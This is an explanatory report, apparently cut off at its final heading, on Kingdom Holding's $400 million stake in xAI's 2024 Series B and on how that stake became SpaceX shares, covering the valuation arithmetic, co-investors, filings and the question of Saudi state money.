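# Kingdom Holding's investment in xAI's $6 billion Series B round of May 2024

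## What did Kingdom Holding buy in May 2024, and who else invested?

Kingdom Holding Company, an investment firm in Riyadh, invested about $400 million in xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in May 2024. The investment was part of xAI's Series B, a $6 billion sale of new shares, and bought roughly 1.7% of the company at the price of that sale. Kingdom Holding's chairman and main owner, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, also invested his own money in the round, but the amount is not public.

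xAI develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced it in July 2023, and that November it released its first model, Grok-1, on his social network X (formerly Twitter). By the following May, according to xAI's announcement of the funding round, it had added Grok-1.5, which could take in longer texts, and Grok-1.5V, which could interpret images. The new money made it one of the richest challengers to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024), which reprinted a Financial Times report, ranked it by capital raised alongside Anthropic, a rival founded two years earlier. SpaceX took xAI over in February 2026, as MEED, a Middle East business publication, reported.

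Prince Alwaleed, a member of the Saudi royal family, became known abroad for buying stakes in large Western companies. Gulf Times' *Saudi Prince Alwaleed sees wealth soar as SpaceX bet pays off*, a Bloomberg story, describes his rescue of the American bank Citigroup in the 1990s and his large bets on Apple and News Corp. Kingdom Holding, founded in 1980, trades on the Saudi stock exchange under the code 4280. The prince owns 78.13% of it, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 16.87%. When the xAI news broke, Al-Monitor's *Saudi Prince Alwaleed bin Talal invests in Elon Musk’s $24B AI startup* reported that the firm also held stakes in Citigroup, the ride-hailing company Lyft, Four Seasons hotels, the George V in Paris and the Savoy in London. The prince also invests his own money through a private office, whose funds are separate from Kingdom Holding's.

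### The price and the percentage

Young companies usually raise money in rounds labeled with successive letters. The company and its new investors first agree on what the business is worth before the investment, which is the pre-money valuation. The investors then buy newly created shares. Their cash goes to the company, not to earlier shareholders, so the amount they pay is added to the pre-money valuation to give the post-money valuation.

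Musk gave the pre-money figure in a post on X: $18 billion, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024), an Associated Press report. Adding the $6 billion gives a post-money valuation of $24 billion. The Series B investors as a group therefore received a quarter of the company. Kingdom Holding's part works out as follows:

- $400 million ÷ $6 billion = 6.7% of the round
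- $400 million ÷ $24 billion = 1.7% of the company

The second calculation requires the post-money valuation. Dividing by the $18 billion valuation in many reports gives 2.2%, which is too high because that valuation excludes the shares xAI issued in the round.

Neither company has disclosed the percentage. Kingdom Holding disclosed the dollar amount seven months after the round. Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024) reported the firm's statement to the exchange that it had put SAR 1.5 billion ($400 million) into xAI's Series C, after investing the same amount in the Series B. That amount is 1.7% of $24 billion, but the firm's stake was 1.7% only if it paid the same price per share as everyone else and the $24 billion valuation covers every xAI share, including any promised to staff. In its own press release, Kingdom Holding Company (2024) put the Series B valuation at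 $25 billion without explaining the difference. At that valuation, the stake would be 1.6%.

Any such percentage applies only to May 2024. When a company issues more shares, existing holders who do not buy in proportion end up with a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution. For instance, if new shares made up a tenth of xAI's enlarged total, a 1.7% stake would shrink to 1.5%, although the holder would own the same number of shares and they might well be worth more. xAI continued to raise large sums, but according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), it did not say how much of that later $20 billion round was debt and how much was equity, so outsiders cannot calculate the dilution from the total raised.

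Neither xAI's announcement nor Kingdom Holding's press release mentions the firm receiving a board seat, a veto or special access to xAI's technology. A holding of this size would not normally bring any of these, but investors can negotiate rights by private contract, and the contracts for this round are not public.

### The other investors

xAI named seven participants in its announcement of 26 May 2024. Two were Saudi, Kingdom Holding and the prince himself, and a third, Vy Capital, was based in Dubai. The other four were American: Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor Equity Partners and the fund manager Fidelity. The list closed with the words "amongst others". xAI said it would use the money to bring its first products to market, build advanced infrastructure and speed up research and development.

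Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia are two of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, and Fidelity is a big American fund manager. Valor is a private equity firm with much closer ties to Musk. According to a profile in Fortune (2026), its head, Antonio Gracias, lent Musk $1 million in Tesla's early days and has sat on the boards of Tesla, SpaceX and several of Musk's other companies, and Valor has invested in nearly all of them.

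xAI did not break the $6 billion down by investor, as Enterprise, a Middle East business newsletter, pointed out that week. Nor was its list complete. Enterprise later reported that another Saudi company, Al Moammar Information Systems, had put $1 million into xAI that same May, from a small fund it had set up to invest in AI companies. The sum is trivial beside Kingdom Holding's. It does show that "amongst others" could cover further Gulf money, and there may be more of it that no one has reported.

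Because the prince and Kingdom Holding are listed separately, his exposure includes both his own investment and his share of the firm's. Kingdom Holding's press release also treats them as two participants in the Series B, and Gulf Times reports that he invested alongside the firm in both of xAI's 2024 rounds. The $400 million is the firm's money alone. The prince owns 78.13% of the firm, so his indirect interest in that investment is about $313 million, in addition to whatever he paid personally.

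Shortly before SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, the prince said his own stake was worth about $4 billion, more than seven times what he had originally invested. By that account, he originally invested less than about $570 million. If that total covers his Twitter shares and both xAI rounds, he personally paid even less in the Series B. If it covers only the Twitter shares, it doesn't limit what he could have paid in the Series B. Gulf Times does not make clear which he meant.

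### Vy Capital

Vy Capital is the least known of the seven and the only one based in the Gulf apart from the two Saudi investors. Alexander Tamas runs it from Dubai. He was previously a partner at the technology investor DST, where he led early investments in Facebook, Airbnb and Twitter, according to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Alexander Tamas*.

Vy has backed Musk for longer than Kingdom Holding has. It first bought SpaceX shares in 2016, when SpaceX was worth about $15 billion, according to *Elon Musk's quietest investor has built a $40B SpaceX stake* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has since invested in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and the Boring Company, which digs tunnels. ThePrint's *Elon Musk’s Twitter bid backed by Vy Capital founder* reported that Vy committed $700 million to the 2022 Twitter takeover, making it the third-biggest outside equity investor. By September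 2026, Vy owned about 3.4% of SpaceX, worth roughly $40 billion, and had a core investment team of four people. The amount it invested in xAI's Series B is not public.

Counting Vy's contribution as Emirati state capital would be a guess, because these accounts identify no state investor in the firm. According to the Berggruen Institute's biography, Vy manages assets for unnamed "leading global endowments and institutions", and Stanciuc mentions no government backer. Those institutions could include a sovereign wealth fund, and a private firm has no general duty to publish its list of clients. Vy's office in Dubai is not evidence of state money, since many private fund managers work from the city.

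### The Twitter shares and the way into xAI

Kingdom Holding and the prince came to xAI through Twitter, where they first bought shares in 2011. When Musk offered to buy the whole company in April 2022, the prince publicly rejected the offer, writing that the price did not "come close" to Twitter's intrinsic value, and Musk mocked him. Gulf Times recounts that within weeks the prince had changed his mind and was predicting that Musk would be an "excellent leader".

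He and the firm then agreed to roll over their shares. In this kind of takeover, most shareholders sell their stock for cash, in this case $54.20 a share. A shareholder who rolls over receives shares in the new private owner instead. The buyer therefore needs less cash, and the shareholder stays invested without putting in new money.

The prince owned 30,100,078 Twitter shares directly and another 4,848,897 through Kingdom Holding, according to his filing with the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022). Together, the 34,948,975 shares made up about 4.6% of the company and were worth $1.89 billion at $54.20 each. He and the firm gave the same value in a joint statement when the deal closed in October 2022. They also said in the statement, which Gulf Business quoted, that they were "jointly the second largest investor after Elon Musk". Some in Washington called for a security review because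 of the foreign shareholders.

Argaam's *Kingdom Holding rolls over 4.85 mln shares in Twitter* (2022) puts Kingdom Holding's own part of the joint figure at SAR 986 million, about $263 million, or 14%. The rest was the prince's. Reporters probably merged the two holdings because the companies involved had nearly identical names. According to the SEC filing, the commitment to Musk's bid came on behalf of two Cayman Islands companies, Kingdom 5-KR-289, which belonged to the prince, and Kingdom 5-KR-252, which belonged to the firm.

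In May 2024 Kingdom Holding spent more on xAI's Series B than its entire Twitter stake had been worth at the takeover price. It paid for new shares in xAI, whereas in the Twitter takeover it had exchanged shares it already held. xAI was therefore a bigger commitment to Musk than Twitter for the listed firm, though not necessarily for the prince.

The Irish Times named Kingdom Holding, Valor, Vy, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as xAI investors that had also backed the Twitter purchase. People familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that backers of Musk's other ventures, including X and SpaceX, got first refusal on the round, so the overlap was partly deliberate. Only one participant, who was unnamed, said that investors who had raised questions about problems at those ventures were excluded. Fortune (2022) listed Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, and the cryptocurrency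 exchange Binance, which put in $500 million, among the equity investors in the Twitter takeover, but xAI named neither in May 2024.

### Two errors in press reports

AGBI's *Prince Alwaleed part of Elon Musk’s $6bn AI funding round* contains two mistakes that each make the Saudi role look much larger than the record supports.

xAI did not name Kingdom Holding or anyone else as the round's lead investor, the one who negotiates the price and terms with the company and usually pays in the most. It wrote of "participation from key investors" and listed Kingdom Holding last of the seven. The firm's $400 million was one fifteenth of the money raised. In March 2025 the prince said that his companies were the second-largest investors in both X and xAI, according to *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. But Kingdom Holding had bought into xAI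 a second time by then, and the size of its total holding would not show who set the terms in May 2024.

The other mistake is the line "Prince Alwaleed invested $1.9bn", which AGBI printed directly under its headline about xAI. A payment of that size would have been almost a third of the Series B. Further down the article, AGBI links the sum to his stake in Twitter, and it matches the value of 34.9 million Twitter shares at the takeover price. The line is misleading even about Twitter, because $1.9 billion was the value of shares he and Kingdom Holding already owned. Rai, reporting for the business news site Zawya, correctly called the prince and Kingdom Holding backers of xAI but credited the whole $1.89 billion Twitter stake to the firm, which held only about a seventh of it.

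## What do the Saudi stock exchange filings show, and what became of the stake?

Kingdom Holding invested $400 million in the Series B in May 2024. Its earliest known statement of that amount came seven months later, in a filing about a different purchase. Two mergers have since turned its xAI shares into SpaceX shares. The firm holds 42.4 million SpaceX shares, worth $7.25 billion on 30 June 2026, but only part of that value comes from the Series B investment.

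### The seven-month gap

xAI's announcement of 26 May 2024 did not say how much Kingdom Holding had paid. The firm may have recorded the purchase in a filing that spring or in a note to its 2024 interim accounts, but neither has come to light.

Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), the other listed Saudi company known to have joined the round, disclosed its investment to the exchange two days after xAI's announcement. Argaam's *MIS invests $1M in xAI* (2024) reported that the filing put the investment at $1 million and the round's pre-money valuation at $18 billion. MIS's board had set aside SAR 40 million for AI investments that January, and the xAI shares used a little under a tenth of that.

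Listed Saudi firms must publish material news, and Kingdom Holding may have thought the purchase too small to qualify. The balance sheet on the Saudi Exchange's *Kingdom Holding Co* page shows net assets of SAR 36.6 billion at the end of 2023, so the SAR 1.5 billion purchase was about 4% of net assets. But the company announced a purchase of exactly the same size in December, so size is a weak explanation for its earlier silence. Whether the exchange's rules required an announcement in May depends on how they define material news, and the lack of one is not by itself evidence of a breach.

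### The filing of 25 December 2024

In its December filing, Kingdom Holding reported investing another SAR 1.5 billion in xAI's next funding round, the Series C. According to Argaam, the firm told the exchange that it had paid from internal resources. It put xAI's valuation at SAR 93.75 billion ($25 billion) in the Series B and SAR 168.75 billion ($45 billion) in the Series C. It gave no financial data for xAI, such as revenue or losses, saying that the company was newly established.

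Kingdom Holding did not disclose the size of its stake in xAI, EnterpriseAM noted. If xAI's $45 billion valuation included the new money, the second $400 million, invested in the Series C, bought about 0.9% of the company. Adding the Series B stake gives 2.6%, but the actual total was somewhat lower because the Series C diluted the earlier shares.

In its press release that day, Kingdom Holding Company said the valuation had risen 80% and that its investment had gained value as a result. The gain per share was probably less than 80%, because part of the rise was cash from the Series C investors.

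The accounts support the claim about internal resources. The two purchases together cost SAR 3 billion, nearly twice the cash that Kingdom Holding held at the start of 2024. But according to its *Annual Report 2024*, the company sold more than $1.5 billion (SAR 5.6 billion) of what it called mature assets during the year and moved money into newer industries. Its debt fell by 16% over the same period. These figures make it unlikely that the purchases were financed mainly by new borrowing.

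### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI took over X in March 2025. The shares that Kingdom Holding had kept through the Twitter takeover now became xAI shares, alongside the ones it had bought for cash.

Kingdom Holding Company's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* puts the firm's total investment in xAI's funding rounds at about $900 million, up $100 million from a year earlier. The report's list of milestones includes only the Series B and Series C. The increase may reflect a further purchase in 2025, and some of it may be rounding.

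SpaceX then took over xAI in February 2026, and xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares. Kingdom Holding told the exchange on 16 February that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, as Argaam's *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B* (2026) reported. Kingdom Holding expected its net asset value (assets minus debts) to rise by SAR 11.6 billion ($3.1 billion).

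Although the merger took place in 2026, Kingdom Holding recorded the gain in its 2025 accounts. Kingdom Holding Company's *2025 Earnings Release* (2026) attributed the same SAR 11.6 billion to the "latest funding round" of xAI and SpaceX. The quarterly figures are consistent with this. Total comprehensive income, which combines profit with changes in the value of certain investments, was about SAR 12 billion in the last quarter of 2025, compared with SAR 2.4 billion to SAR 3.2 billion in each of the previous three quarters.

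The merger price was weak evidence of the stake's value because Musk ran both companies, so it did not come from bargaining between an independent buyer and seller. Accounting rules sort asset values into three levels by how they are measured. Kingdom Holding's stake was in Level 3, for values based on estimates that outsiders cannot check against a market. It moved to Level 1, for assets with a quoted market price, only when SpaceX listed.

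On 4 June 2026, eight days before SpaceX's listing, Kingdom Holding said in a filing that it owned 0.34% of SpaceX and that Prince Alwaleed personally owned a further 0.29%, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO* (2026). The company valued its stake at SAR 16.76 billion ($4.47 billion) in its accounts for 31 March. Its *1Q 2026 Earnings Release* (2026), published in April, had not shown SpaceX separately.

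Kingdom Holding's $4.47 billion stake works out to about 1.8% of xAI, which the merger valued at $250 billion. The Series B investment alone had bought roughly 1.7% in May 2024. Kingdom Holding had since more than doubled its spending on xAI and added its X shares, but its percentage had barely changed because xAI had issued so many new shares to others.

### What the shares have been worth

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The values below come from Kingdom Holding's filing after the listing, as reported in Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026), and from its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026). The price for March and the value at the offer price are calculated from the number of shares.

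| Date | Price per share | Value of 42.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 (carrying value) | about $105 | $4.47 billion |
| 12 June 2026 (offer price) | $135.00 | $5.72 billion |
| 12 June 2026 (close) | $160.95 | $6.83 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $170.86 | $7.25 billion |

The jump of nearly 53% in the Arab News headline is measured from the March carrying value to the first day's close. The shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, so much of the jump reflects the offer price being higher than the merger valuation.

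Arab News repeated the 0.34% figure after the listing, but the stake was probably nearer 0.32% by then. SpaceX sold 555.6 million new shares in the offering. Its valuation of $1.77 trillion at $135 a share implies about 13.1 billion shares, including those it planned to issue for pending acquisitions.

Kingdom Holding published its third-quarter results in early November 2026. *أرباح "المملكة القابضة" السعودية تهوي 62% في الربع الثالث* (2026), in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, covers the firm's profit but gives no value for the SpaceX shares on 30 September.

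The stake's June value is a poor guide to its present value because the share price has moved a good deal since. The price fell by as much as 11% in August after SpaceX's first results as a listed company, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. On 21 October it was up 10% before the market opened, after strong third-quarter revenue and news that Musk was considering a merger with Tesla, according to Sky News Arabia's *سهم "SpaceX" يقفز بـ 10% بعد تحقيق نموا قويا وطرح فكرة الاندماج* (2026). By mid-November it was falling again, according to Ehsan's *Saudi Arabia’s Wealth Fund Has 80% of Its U.S. Stock Portfolio* (2026). Every $10 change in the price changes the value of Kingdom Holding's shares by $424 million.

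### Why the gains are not in the firm's profit

Kingdom Holding classifies the SpaceX shares as an investment at fair value through other comprehensive income. At each reporting date, it revalues them at the market price and records the change in a reserve within shareholders' equity, so the change does not affect the profit on its income statement.

International accounting rules allow companies to choose this treatment for shares they do not hold for trading, but the choice is irreversible. Even if Kingdom Holding sold the SpaceX shares, the gain would stay out of its profit. Dividends from the shares would normally count toward profit.

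In 2025, Kingdom Holding's shareholders earned a net profit of SAR 2.1 billion, but total comprehensive income was SAR 20.5 billion. The fair value reserve rose from minus SAR 2.4 billion to plus SAR 15.6 billion during the year, mainly because of xAI and SpaceX, though other shares also gained.

In the first half of 2026, Kingdom Holding's profit fell by 28% to SAR 602 million, while shareholders' equity rose by 17% to SAR 68.2 billion. Equity fell in the first quarter, then rose by SAR 11.3 billion in the second, when the SpaceX shares gained SAR 10.4 billion. By the end of June, the SpaceX shares made up 27% of the firm's gross asset value, its own estimate of the value of its assets before subtracting debt.

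Third-quarter profit fell 61.7% to SAR 304.2 million. Al-Eqtisadiah attributes the fall mainly to a one-off gain in the same quarter of 2025, when Kingdom Holding reversed an earlier write-down of an investment. According to the firm's 2025 results, the investment was in the hotel group Accor and the reversal was worth SAR 500 million. Profit did not reflect the SpaceX windfall or any later fall in its value.

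Profit excludes losses in the same way. In the first quarter of 2026, falling stock markets reduced the value of the listed shares the firm owned, and its total comprehensive income was minus SAR 1.5 billion, but it still reported a profit of SAR 269 million.

### How much of the gain comes from the Series B?

Kingdom Holding put $900 million into xAI's funding rounds, and its SpaceX shares were worth $6.83 billion on their first day, a return of 7.6 times. This overstates the return because some of the SpaceX shares started out as Twitter shares, which were worth about $263 million at the 2022 takeover price. Including them raises the starting value to $1.16 billion and lowers the return to 5.9 times. A true return on cost would use what the firm originally paid for its Twitter shares, which could be quite different from their value in 2022.

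Neither figure is the return on the Series B. Kingdom Holding has not published how many of its 42.4 million shares come from Twitter, the Series B, the Series C or any later purchase, and it paid a different price each time. It is still possible to set rough limits on the Series B return.

At least 86% of Kingdom Holding's SpaceX shares should come from the xAI rounds, and the rest from its Twitter shares. In 2022 the prince rolled over about six times as many Twitter shares as the firm did. Even if his whole 0.29% of SpaceX came from those shares, the firm's Twitter shares would account for only about 0.05% of SpaceX, or 14% of its holding. The actual proportion from Twitter is probably lower, because the prince also invested in xAI.

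Kingdom Holding spent the same amount on the Series B and the Series C, but it paid less per share in the Series B and so got more shares. A later purchase of $100 million, at the Series C price or higher, would have bought at most a quarter as many shares as the Series C. On those assumptions, the Series B accounts for at least 38% of the total holding. It can't account for much more than 65%, because the rise in xAI's valuation limits how much more the Series C shares could have cost.

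On the first day of trading, the shares from the Series B were worth an estimated $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion, or about 6.5 to 11 times the $400 million. A figure near the middle of that range seems more likely than either end. The estimate would be wrong if the prince or the firm had already sold some of their X or xAI shares. The gain is unrealized and rises and falls with SpaceX's share price.

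### The lock-up

Kingdom Holding told the exchange that a lock-up restricted sales of its SpaceX shares for up to 180 days from the listing, "with certain early release provisions" that depended partly on SpaceX's earnings reports and share price. Counting from 12 June, the full 180 days end on 9 December 2026.

SpaceX has reported earnings twice since the listing, in August and October, so Kingdom Holding may already have been free to sell some of its shares. The filing did not give the price thresholds or the number of shares in each release. Kingdom Holding is not known to have sold any.

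Kingdom Holding's shares surged at the open on Sunday 14 June, the first Saudi trading day after SpaceX's listing, as Nair (2026) reported in *SpaceX surge further boosts Saudi billionaire prince’s fortune*. They closed 6.4% lower, at SAR 13.50. Al-Eqtisadiah's *سبيس إكس" يصعد .. و"المملكة القابضة" يهبط 6% تحت ضغط سؤال التسييل* (2026) linked the fall to investors asking when the firm could turn its stake into cash. The price probably already reflected some of the good news, since the shares had doubled between the start of the year and 3 June. At the 14 June close, the market valued the whole of Kingdom Holding at about SAR 50 billion, roughly twice the value of its SpaceX shares alone.

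The firm paid a special dividend of about SAR 1 billion on 9 July, before SpaceX had published any results as a listed company. Its chief financial officer attributed the payment to lower debt and finance costs and did not mention proceeds from SpaceX.

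## Does Kingdom Holding's money count as Saudi state money?

Only a small part of Kingdom Holding's money counts as Saudi state money if judged by ownership. PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owned 16.87% of Kingdom Holding when the firm bought into xAI, so about $67 million of the $400 million invested belonged indirectly to the state. Prince Alwaleed has enough votes to decide how the firm invests all of its money. It is harder to judge how freely he decides, because the government detained him in 2017 and has never published the terms of his release.

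### PIF's purchase in May 2022

Prince Alwaleed owned 95% of Kingdom Holding until May 2022. On 19 May he agreed to sell 625 million shares, 16.87% of the company, to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) at SAR 9.09 each, and the trade was due on the exchange three days later, according to Argaam's *Prince Alwaleed sells 16.87% stake in Kingdom Holding to PIF* (2022). The total was SAR 5.68 billion (about $1.5 billion, misprinted in some reports as $1.05 billion). The prince kept 78.13%, and other shareholders own the remaining 5%.

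PIF appears to have paid the market price. Kingdom Holding's shares rose 6.6% to SAR 9.69 in early trading on 22 May 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Saudi Arabia Buys $1.5 Billion Stake in Prince Alwaleed’s Firm* (2022), so the previous close was about SAR 9.09. Without a large discount or premium, the price doesn't suggest that the state was taking the shares cheaply or helping the prince out, though it doesn't prove that he wanted to sell.

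PIF's money went to the prince, not to Kingdom Holding. Rahman, in *Prince Alwaleed sells 16.87% stake in Kingdom Holding to PIF*, described the company as the seller, but the shares came from the prince's own holding, which fell by exactly as many percentage points as PIF gained. Kingdom Holding therefore received no money from the sale to spend on xAI. The company was also not short of funds at the time. Rahman reported that it had recently sold half its stake in the Four Seasons hotel group for SAR 8.29 billion, more than five times what it later spent on the Series B.

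The prince may have used some of the $1.5 billion from PIF for his personal investment in the Series B. If he did, the money was already his own, because he had sold shares of equal value to get it.

### How much of the $400 million belonged to the state?

An owner's indirect part of an asset, or look-through share, comes from multiplying the ownership percentages along the chain. For Kingdom Holding's investment in the Series B, there is only one step:

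| Owner of Kingdom Holding | Stake | Look-through share of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Alwaleed | 78.13% | $313 million |
| PIF | 16.87% | $67 million |
| Other shareholders | 5.00% | $20 million |

PIF's $67 million was 1.1% of the $6 billion round and bought about 0.28% of xAI at the $24 billion post-money valuation. The state's share could be slightly higher if other government bodies hold some of the remaining 5% of Kingdom Holding. If they held all of it, the total would be under $90 million.

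PIF's look-through share measures its exposure to gains and losses on an asset, but gives it no rights over that asset. PIF owns shares in Kingdom Holding, and only Kingdom Holding can sell or vote the SpaceX shares it received for its xAI stake. PIF benefits when Kingdom Holding's share price rises or when the firm pays a dividend. For example, the special dividend of July 2026 paid SAR 0.27 a share, or about SAR 169 million to PIF.

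### Who controls the firm?

All of Kingdom Holding's shares carry equal voting rights. The prince holds 78.13% of them, so he can pass resolutions without any other shareholder's support, even those that need a three-quarters majority. He belongs to the royal family, but his biography in the 2025 annual report lists no government post.

One of Kingdom Holding's nine directors, Abdulmajeed Alhagbani, is a PIF executive. The company appointed him on 22 May 2022, the day set for the share sale, according to Argaam's *KHC appoints new board member* (2022). At the time, he ran PIF's investments in Middle Eastern and North African securities. The report does not mention who nominated him, but the timing makes it very likely that the seat came with the shares.

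Alhagbani also sits on Kingdom Holding's investment committee, which approves major investments on the board's behalf. In 2025 it had five members, according to Kingdom Holding Company: the prince as chairman, Alhagbani, and three of the firm's executives. Alhagbani attended all four meetings that year. The seat gives a PIF official early knowledge of the firm's plans and a chance to object, though one vote in five cannot stop a purchase that the prince wants.

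It is unclear whether he voted on the xAI investment, because the published list of committee members covers 2025 and the firm joined the Series B in 2024. He was already a director when the firm invested, whether that was in May 2024, when xAI announced the round, or in July, the month the firm's chief financial officer gives in the annual report. PIF could therefore have raised concerns through him if the purchase was put to the board.

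A second link to PIF has less bearing on xAI. Khalid Kreidie, who oversees Kingdom Holding's investments inside Saudi Arabia, worked at PIF from 2016 to 2025. He joined Kingdom Holding after both of its 2024 investments in xAI, and his job does not cover foreign companies.

### The detention of 2017

In November 2017 the Saudi authorities began rounding up princes, ministers and businessmen in what they called a crackdown on corruption. They held many of them, including Prince Alwaleed, at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman gave the orders, according to Middle East Eye. He also chairs PIF, now the second-largest shareholder in Prince Alwaleed's company.

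The authorities released Prince Alwaleed on 27 January 2018, after 83 days in detention. A senior official told reporters that the prince had reached a settlement and would remain head of his company, but declined to give the other terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Arabia frees Prince Alwaleed and other billionaires held since November* (2018). Most of the detainees reached financial settlements. It is not known whether Alwaleed handed over any money or assets.

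That March the prince told Bloomberg that he had a "confidential and secret agreement" with the government and had to respect it. He said the process was still going on (The New Arab, *Prince Alwaleed says he struck 'secret deal' with Saudi government*). He also said anyone could verify that he still owned 95% of Kingdom Holding, and that he was talking to the sovereign wealth fund about investing together in Saudi projects (Hürriyet Daily News, *Prince claims secret deal with Saudi gov't*). He said he had supported the king and the crown prince "before, during, and after detention" (The Real Deal, *Prince Alwaleed on his 83-day detention in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton*, 2018).

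These statements are poor evidence of what he thought or had agreed to. He was talking about the government that had just released him, under an agreement he could not describe, and criticism might have had serious consequences for him.

The 2022 share sale could have been a late part of the settlement, though no public document connects the two. The prince had said the process was unfinished, and he was already in talks with PIF. But the sale came more than four years after his release, and PIF paid him $1.5 billion for the shares, which would be unusual for a penalty.

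The detention shows that the government was able and willing to punish him severely, so he would have good reason to avoid an investment that the crown prince opposed. But the detention is not evidence that anyone told him to invest in xAI, and no evidence of such an instruction has come to light.

An owner's vulnerability to the state is also a problematic test for state money, since most large Saudi fortunes would meet it, as would the $1 million that Al Moammar Information Systems put into the Series B. The authorities rounded up about 350 suspects in the same campaign, and other rich Saudis could see what had happened to them. Someone worried mainly about political pressure might accept that conclusion, but it would apply to Saudi investors in general and do little to distinguish Kingdom Holding from the rest.

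### Signs of closeness to PIF

When SpaceX's listing raised the value of Kingdom Holding's shares in June 2026, the firm called the gain a milestone for its long-term strategy and its partnership with PIF, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake*. Hussein Al-Attas, a financial adviser, told the newspaper that having PIF as a major shareholder had given the firm more financial flexibility and helped it withstand swings in technology stocks.

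Neither statement is strong evidence that PIF was involved in the investment. A Saudi company has good reason to share credit for a success with the sovereign wealth fund. Al-Attas's argument is plausible if lenders and business partners find PIF's presence reassuring, but the 2022 sale put no cash into Kingdom Holding. In its August earnings release, Kingdom Holding Company (2026) traced the SpaceX stake to its first Twitter investment and mentioned PIF only in connection with a football club.

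That club, Al Hilal, is better evidence of a working relationship. On 16 April 2026 Kingdom Holding Company (2026) told the exchange that it had agreed to buy 70% of the club from PIF for SAR 840 million ($224 million), which valued the club at SAR 1.2 billion. Al Watan's *انتهت الحكاية والتكهنات* (2026) reported on 1 September that the firm had completed the purchase, meeting the conditions and paying in full. PIF kept the other 30%, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *الهلال يدشن حقبة ما بعد الاستحواذ .. إدارة جديدة وقميص ثالث* (2026), so the two are now co-owners.

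Alhagbani was an executive at the seller and a director of the buyer, and he had sat on Al Hilal's board since 2023. Kingdom Holding's filing named PIF as a related party and disclosed that Alhagbani had an indirect interest in the deal. The filing gave three years of the club's revenue but no profit or loss, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the price favored either side.

The sale of Al-Hilal to Kingdom Holding also counts against calling the company an arm of the state. Brown (2026), in *Al-Hilal deal puts SAR1.2bn price on Saudi football flagship*, called the sale a major step in Saudi Arabia's privatization program, and it could only be a privatization if the buyer was private.

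In its annual report, Kingdom Holding often refers to Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil, and promises that its domestic portfolio will show "consistency with national priorities". But the firm holds its SpaceX shares outside that portfolio, and Saudi companies have an obvious reason to praise the plan whether or not it guides their decisions.

### The Twitter investment came first

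The prince and his firm had owned Twitter shares for eleven years when PIF bought into Kingdom Holding in May 2022. Earlier that month, the prince had announced their promise to roll the shares over, but he and PIF may already have been negotiating.

This history offers an ordinary commercial explanation for the xAI investment. Kingdom Holding had first refusal on the Series B because it was one of Musk's existing backers, through a stake it had acquired without PIF. The history is weaker evidence about the decision to spend another $400 million, because Kingdom Holding made that decision in 2024, when PIF was a shareholder and a PIF executive sat on its board.

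### The state's direct holdings

The Saudi state has since put far more money into Musk's companies directly. HUMAIN (2026), an AI company owned by PIF, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's Series E round shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI, and that its xAI shares had become SpaceX shares. The investment was 7.5 times Kingdom Holding's in the Series B and about 44 times PIF's look-through share of that investment. HUMAIN and xAI are also partnering to build 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia.

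It is hard to dispute that HUMAIN's money is state money, since PIF owns the company. By contrast, xAI did not name PIF or any PIF company among its investors in May 2024.

PIF also reports a SpaceX holding of its own. On 30 June 2026 it held more than 154 million shares, worth $26.34 billion, according to Gad's *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June* (2026). By 30 September the holding was worth $23.25 billion, about 80% of the US shares that PIF had to report, according to Arab News' *SpaceX makes up 80% of Saudi sovereign wealth fund’s US stock investments* (2026).

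It is unclear whether these totals include HUMAIN's shares. They come from a quarterly report that large investment managers file with the US securities regulator, which generally covers shares managed by companies the filer controls. HUMAIN's shares are plausibly included, unless it files its own report. Adding its $3 billion to the $23.25 billion could count the same shares twice. It would also mix what HUMAIN paid with what PIF's shares are now worth.

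Even if PIF's report includes HUMAIN's shares, they could account for only a fraction of the 154 million. HUMAIN would have received roughly 30 million SpaceX shares if the merger valued its xAI stake at close to what it had just paid. In April, PIF was in talks to invest nearly $5 billion in SpaceX's offering, which would have bought about 37 million shares at the offer price. Even if PIF made that purchase in full, more than half of the 154 million shares must have come from somewhere else, such as a bigger purchase in the offering or an older stake in one of Musk's companies.

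PIF's look-through share of Kingdom Holding's SpaceX stake is about 7.2 million shares, less than 5% of the number that PIF reported holding itself.

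## What are the arguments over Gulf money in US frontier AI developers?

The US government can review a foreign investor's small stake in an AI company if the stake brings control or certain rights, such as a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Kingdom Holding is not known to have had such rights at xAI, and its purchase was far below the size at which state-backed investors must notify the government. Most political objections to Gulf money concern governments and much larger sums, so they apply only weakly to a stake of about 1.7%.

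### When can the government review a minority stake?

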